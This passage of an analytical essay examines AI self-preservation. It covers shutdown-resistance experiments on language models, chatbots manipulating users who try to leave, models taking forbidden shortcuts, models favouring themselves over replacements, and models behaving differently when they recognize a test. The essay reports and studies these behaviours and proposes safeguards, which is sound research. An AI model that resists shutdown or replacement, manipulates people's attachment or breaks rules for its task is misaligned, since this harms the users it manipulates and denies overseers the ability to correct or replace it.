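| Protection costs people more than it saves them | Accepts the risk | Protects itself if the task requires it | Protects itself |
| It could make people fonder of it | Does so only if that serves them | Does so if it helps the task | Does so |

A tester can distinguish a machine that guards its task from one that guards itself only by offering a substitute or letting the machine finish the task first. Thorstad also notes, about the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive, that a machine may have several goals, and some, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with its survival.

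A purely altruistic robot can also fail these tests by mistake, for example because it hasn't heard that Edith is moving. The tester should make sure the robot knows the facts, then vary them one at a time.

### A habit that outlives its reason

While a machine is in training, staying intact nearly always helps the people it serves. A machine that protects itself for their sake will therefore behave the same way, and earn the same score, as one that protects itself whether or not it helps them, so training could produce either. The second kind would have acquired through training the extra weight on survival that Russell warned designers not to add, and nobody would notice until people wanted the machine gone.

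John Stuart Mill described a similar change in people in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He says that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it for what it buys, but they can come to associate it so strongly with those things that they want it for itself. Some keep wanting more of it when they no longer want the things it could buy. Mill thought that people could come to love virtue in the same way, and he approved of that. A robot that came to value helping people for its own sake would do little harm, but one that came to value its own survival in this way could keep protecting itself even when that no longer served anyone's preferences.

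The psychologist Gordon Allport called such motives functionally autonomous. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but come to work independently of them. One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He may now be a wealthy banker, but he still longs for the sea.

Programs can also learn the wrong goal when two goals always coincide in training. In an experiment that Thorstad cites, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, playing as skilfully as before.

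*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested how far a model's learned defence of its own existence can spread. The researchers trained language models on short answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving because a shutdown would lose things such as working relationships and unfinished work. They then held longer conversations with the models about 36 new situations, including replacement and lockout, and had another model score each conversation for self-preservation from 1 to 10. A conversation that scored 8 contained clear arguments for staying on, but no refusal or deception.

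The researchers instilled this trait on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show that it arises by accident. The models also learned to cite mostly losses to people, which are the right reasons for derived self-protection. To find out whether the models learned those reasons or only the habit of arguing, researchers would have to remove the losses and see whether the models stopped arguing.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that training never separates the two motives. Designers can separate them on purpose by including cases in which the owner wants the robot scrapped or an identical robot is ready to replace it. A habit that is no longer rewarded should also fade if the machine keeps learning. Suppose the care robot has learned to value its survival at $13,000, and each piece of evidence that nobody wants it moves that figure a tenth of the way to the true value, zero. After 22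 pieces of evidence, the figure would be about $1,280.

However, self-protection can keep a machine from getting that evidence. A robot that always avoids the stairs never finds out that nobody minds any more if it falls down them. Many machines also stop learning when they leave the factory. The humanoid that keeps protecting its hands after its owner has fitted cheap ones already has a habit that no longer has a reason. Its designers at least know how much weight they gave the hands, but if a general-purpose model learned in training to give weight to its own survival, there would be no record of how much.

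### Changing the wishes it serves

Even a machine designed only to satisfy people's preferences may be able to change them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes how algorithms that select social media content could do this. An algorithm that maximizes clicks can learn what people like, but it can also gradually change them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm may push its users toward extremes without understanding what a political view is. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence of how many people the algorithms have changed.

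A care robot could have a similar incentive. If Edith becomes fonder of it, she gains more from keeping it, so under some ways of measuring her gains, making her fonder of it serves her. Eventually, the robot's main reason for surviving might be her wish to keep it, which the robot itself had produced.

Whether the robot has this incentive depends on which of Edith's wishes count. Carroll and colleagues (2024), who include Russell, studied the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They treat a person's preferences as a part of the world that the machine's actions can change. Write s<sub>t</sub> for the state of the world at time t, a<sub>t</sub> for the machine's action and θ<sub>t</sub> for the person's preferences. A designer could add up either of these rewards over time:

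r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>; θ<sub>t</sub>) or r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>; θ<sub>0</sub>)

The reward on the left scores each moment by the wishes the person has at that moment, while the one on the right scores every moment by the wishes they started with.

Suppose Edith has only just met the robot and isn't attached to it. A newer model would be worth $500 more to her over the coming year. But the robot could use its first weeks to make her so fond of it that keeping it would be worth $4,000 to her. The table compares this with letting the newer model replace it, an option that scores zero.

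| Wishes that count | Score for winning her over and staying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | $3,500 | The robot wins her over |
| Those she started with | −$500 | It makes way, but would also ignore any fondness that grew by itself |
| Today's, updated every day | −$500 by today's wishes | It makes way, but may try to prevent fondness |

A robot that goes by Edith's present wishes gives no value to her future fondness for it, so it has no reason to encourage that fondness. But it may foresee that she will grow fond of it anyway and then keep it when, by her present wishes, she would do better to replace it. That gives the robot a reason to be cold to her. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what such a machine should aim for and found that each either risked influence that people wouldn't want or made the machine too cautious.

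One can object that making Edith need something she already has does not benefit her. The $3,500 arises only because the designer counts a satisfied wish as a gain, even if the robot created the wish. If satisfying the wish counts only as avoiding a loss, winning her over scores −$500 and the incentive disappears.

That seems right about a fondness the robot creates to keep its place, but it is too sweeping in general. A robot that taught Edith to enjoy opera would do her good, even though she had never wished to enjoy it. So designers have to distinguish new wishes that enrich her life from those that merely tie her to the machine. The robot can't be the only judge of this when its own survival depends on the answer.

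Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, show how chatbots can influence users when their makers profit from it. Most of these apps earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular ones. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the chatbot's reply, 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the farewell, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used any, so the average for all six was about 31%.

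In an experiment with 1,161 adults, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea that the companion exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
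| A demand for an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Of the five manipulative replies, the plea that sounded most like a chatbot's concern for its own existence kept people in the conversation for the shortest time. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but guilt and enjoyment did not. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Staying another minute out of curiosity or annoyance is very different from wanting to keep a particular machine. The experiment shows that a chatbot can delay people from leaving, but not that it can make them attached to it.

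### Machines that people cannot part with

Attachment could also help machines persist, even if no machine tries to cause it. Owners keep the machines they are fondest of, and makers copy the designs that sell and last. Suppose two equally useful kinds of robot, one plain and one endearing, each start with half the market. Every year, owners scrap 20% of the plain robots but only 10% of the endearing ones, and replace them in proportion to the robots still in use. After ten years, 76% of the robots are endearing, and after twenty years, 91% are.

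GPT-4o's six-month reprieve after users protested shows that people's fondness for a particular model can keep it running. But the inference from being endearing to being self-interested is weak. An endearing robot might still go to be recycled without complaint and show no preference between itself and an identical robot. In that case, the market would have given people what they like, much as breeders have made dogs more endearing for centuries without most owners feeling cheated.

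The reply is that this kind of selection favours any trait that delays a robot's scrapping, including traits that do its owner no good. A robot whose records are hard to transfer to a successor may be kept as long as one that is excellent company. A whole product line could then behave as though its continuation were an end in itself, even though every robot in it would pass the tests of cost and indifference.

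So far there is little evidence that this is happening. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and, unlike the other apps, sold no premium add-ons at the time of the audit. That fits the idea that commercial pressure leads to manipulation, but one app is not enough to tell whether its funding or its wellness purpose accounts for the difference. Chai carried adverts and still had the lowest manipulation rate among the other five.

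In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to give up the app and to criticize it to others. Needy or coercive language did the most damage. Chatbots that plead with users to stay may therefore lose out in the market to those that prolong conversations by always offering something more to say.

### What language models do when told to stop

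Several recent experiments help separate these motives in language models. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a version of the test in which a shutdown interrupts a series of maths problems. When they instructed it beforehand to allow the shutdown, it complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, it complied every time, even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

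In another test, the shutdown came after Gemini had handed in its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, even without the clearer instructions. A self-interested model would still have had a reason to resist at that point, but a model that was only trying to finish its task would not.

A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post suggests instead that Gemini may see that survival is useful for its goals but give more weight to explicit instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival could remain. Gemini may also not have believed that anything was at stake. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge.

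It also matters whether a model can tell who is asking. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and asked seven models to respond, 63,000 times in all. In these tests the models could check whether the request came from the authorized operator. They failed to comply in between 0.8% and 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In smaller tests, the researchers removed the means of checking, or hid an unauthorized request in the data that the model was reading. These are the results for a set of command-line tasks:

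| Model | Failed to comply, could check | Failed to comply, couldn't check | Stopped for an unauthorized request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

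Fable 5 would look perfectly obedient without the last two columns and stubborn without the first. Its results resemble those of a robot that obeys its owner and ignores a thief, and they don't suggest a model that wants to keep running no matter who asks it to stop.

When the models could check whether the request was genuine, they resisted least if the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This held in all three sets of tasks. It is consistent with a model guarding its work, as are some of the reasons models gave, such as that they had nearly finished. But some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues also point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant, so their experiment does not show whether these models would try to change people's wish to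 keep them.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied whether breaking the rules helped with the task. Ten models were given seven kinds of work, each with a shortcut, such as spending another team's credits. The models took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route worked, and in 37 of 210 when it did not. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it about 8% of the time if it was useful and 0.5% if it was not. Describing the stakes in existential terms made almost no difference. Only some of the tasks involved keeping something running, so the results are better evidence about task-driven behaviour than about survival.

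*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing how models behave when a substitute is available. The researchers asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed successor. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the successor. A machine with only derived self-protection should almost never do this, because its role makes no difference to what people would gain.

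Thirteen of the models did it in more than 40% of cases. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Presenting the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% for Qwen3-30B, and from 33.2% to 16.7% for the variant that reasons before answering.

These figures look like evidence of self-interest, but advocacy could also explain them. The models themselves did not face replacement, and a model that argues for whichever side it is given may have no stake in either. In partial reply, Migliarini and colleagues had each model judge the same cases as a neutral outsider. The models' answers in that role matched their answers as the successor much more consistently than their answers as the system in service, so most of the distortion came from resisting replacement. But the successor was better, so an advocate biased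 towards it would often have been right anyway. The researchers say their score measures choices, not the motives behind them.

A low score doesn't prove good judgement either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered under its own name, it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower published scores. A purely altruistic machine would object to a worse replacement because people would be worse off.

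### Whether behaviour can show self-interest

Some researchers would say that experiments like these can't establish self-interest. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a small model must choose between KEEP and STOP, and cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. Gerson and Aditya observe in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that many motives could plausibly lead to the same action. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that deletes important material because its instructions conflict or because it has misunderstood them. *Model Incrimination* therefore treats worrying behaviour as the start of an investigation, in which researchers first list the possible causes.

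They are right that one action proves very little. But functional self-interest is a pattern of behaviour, so varied tests can give good evidence of it. If the care robot kept preferring itself to an identical twin, even though this was worse for Edith and nobody was attached to the robot, confusion would be a poor explanation. Researchers could still be wrong, because every series of tests leaves out some situations and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Biyani and colleagues had other models estimate how likely their transcripts were to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 94.8% and 97.5% for the two sets of standard benchmark tasks but 78.8% for tests built from real developers' conversations, so those tests are probably harder to recognize.

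The sceptics have a stronger case if "self-interest" means that survival matters to the machine in a way it could feel. None of the four tests can show that. An agency can decide whether to trust a robot with its own off switch without knowing whether the robot has this kind of self-interest, but someone who wonders whether scrapping the robot would wrong it needs to know.

### Keeping self-protection derived

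To prevent a habit from lasting after the reason for it is gone, a designer can have the robot recalculate the value of its survival for each decision, based on what people want now. The robot would learn how likely a fall is to damage it, without learning a fixed aversion to falling. When Edith moves in with her daughter and nobody else wants the robot, the $13,000 would drop to zero as soon as the robot learned this.

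This safeguard does not stop the robot from influencing Edith's preferences, because a robot that had won her over last month would count her new fondness in full today. The designer must therefore also bar the robot from making people more attached to it so that they will keep it. The agency, not the robot, should ask Edith whether she wants a newer model. The designer should also reward the robot for how well she sleeps or how often she sees her friends, and never for how much she wants to keep it.

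A ban on all influence over Edith's decision to keep the robot would go too far, since she may grow fond of any robot that is kind to her. A more sensible rule would forbid only behavior that makes sense as a way of getting her to keep it. A tester could ask whether the robot would say the same thing if it were leaving tomorrow whatever Edith decided. It would still tell her that her sister rang, but it probably wouldn't say "I'd be lost without you."

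Testing with substitutes can reveal a self-preference that the designer failed to prevent. The agency could have the care robot plan a trip to the chemist, first for an identical robot and then for itself. If it would send the other robot by the short, riskier route to spare Edith a $200 wait, but would take the safer route itself, it is giving its own survival extra weight. The agency should repeat such tests whenever the software changes, and should not train the robot on them. Migliarini and colleagues warn that training a model to lower its score on their benchmark would hide the behaviour without removing its cause.

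*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a different objective, which doesn't depend on what people actually want. The machine tries to preserve people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals. In the paper's measure, a person who is certain to achieve whichever of k goals she chooses has log<sub>2</sub> k units of power. If Edith could choose among eight such goals with the robot's help and four without it, losing the robot would reduce her power from three units to two. Making her fonder of the robot would not help it meet its objective unless that also changed what she could do.

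Heitzig and Potham expect such a machine to protect both people and itself from harm and to accept correction, though they leave the practical trials to a companion paper. It would still protect itself for people's sake, but based on what they can do rather than what they want. Edith's ability to switch the robot off is part of her power, so the robot would have a reason to let her. Until she did, it would keep avoiding puddles, even if she would be glad for it to rust.
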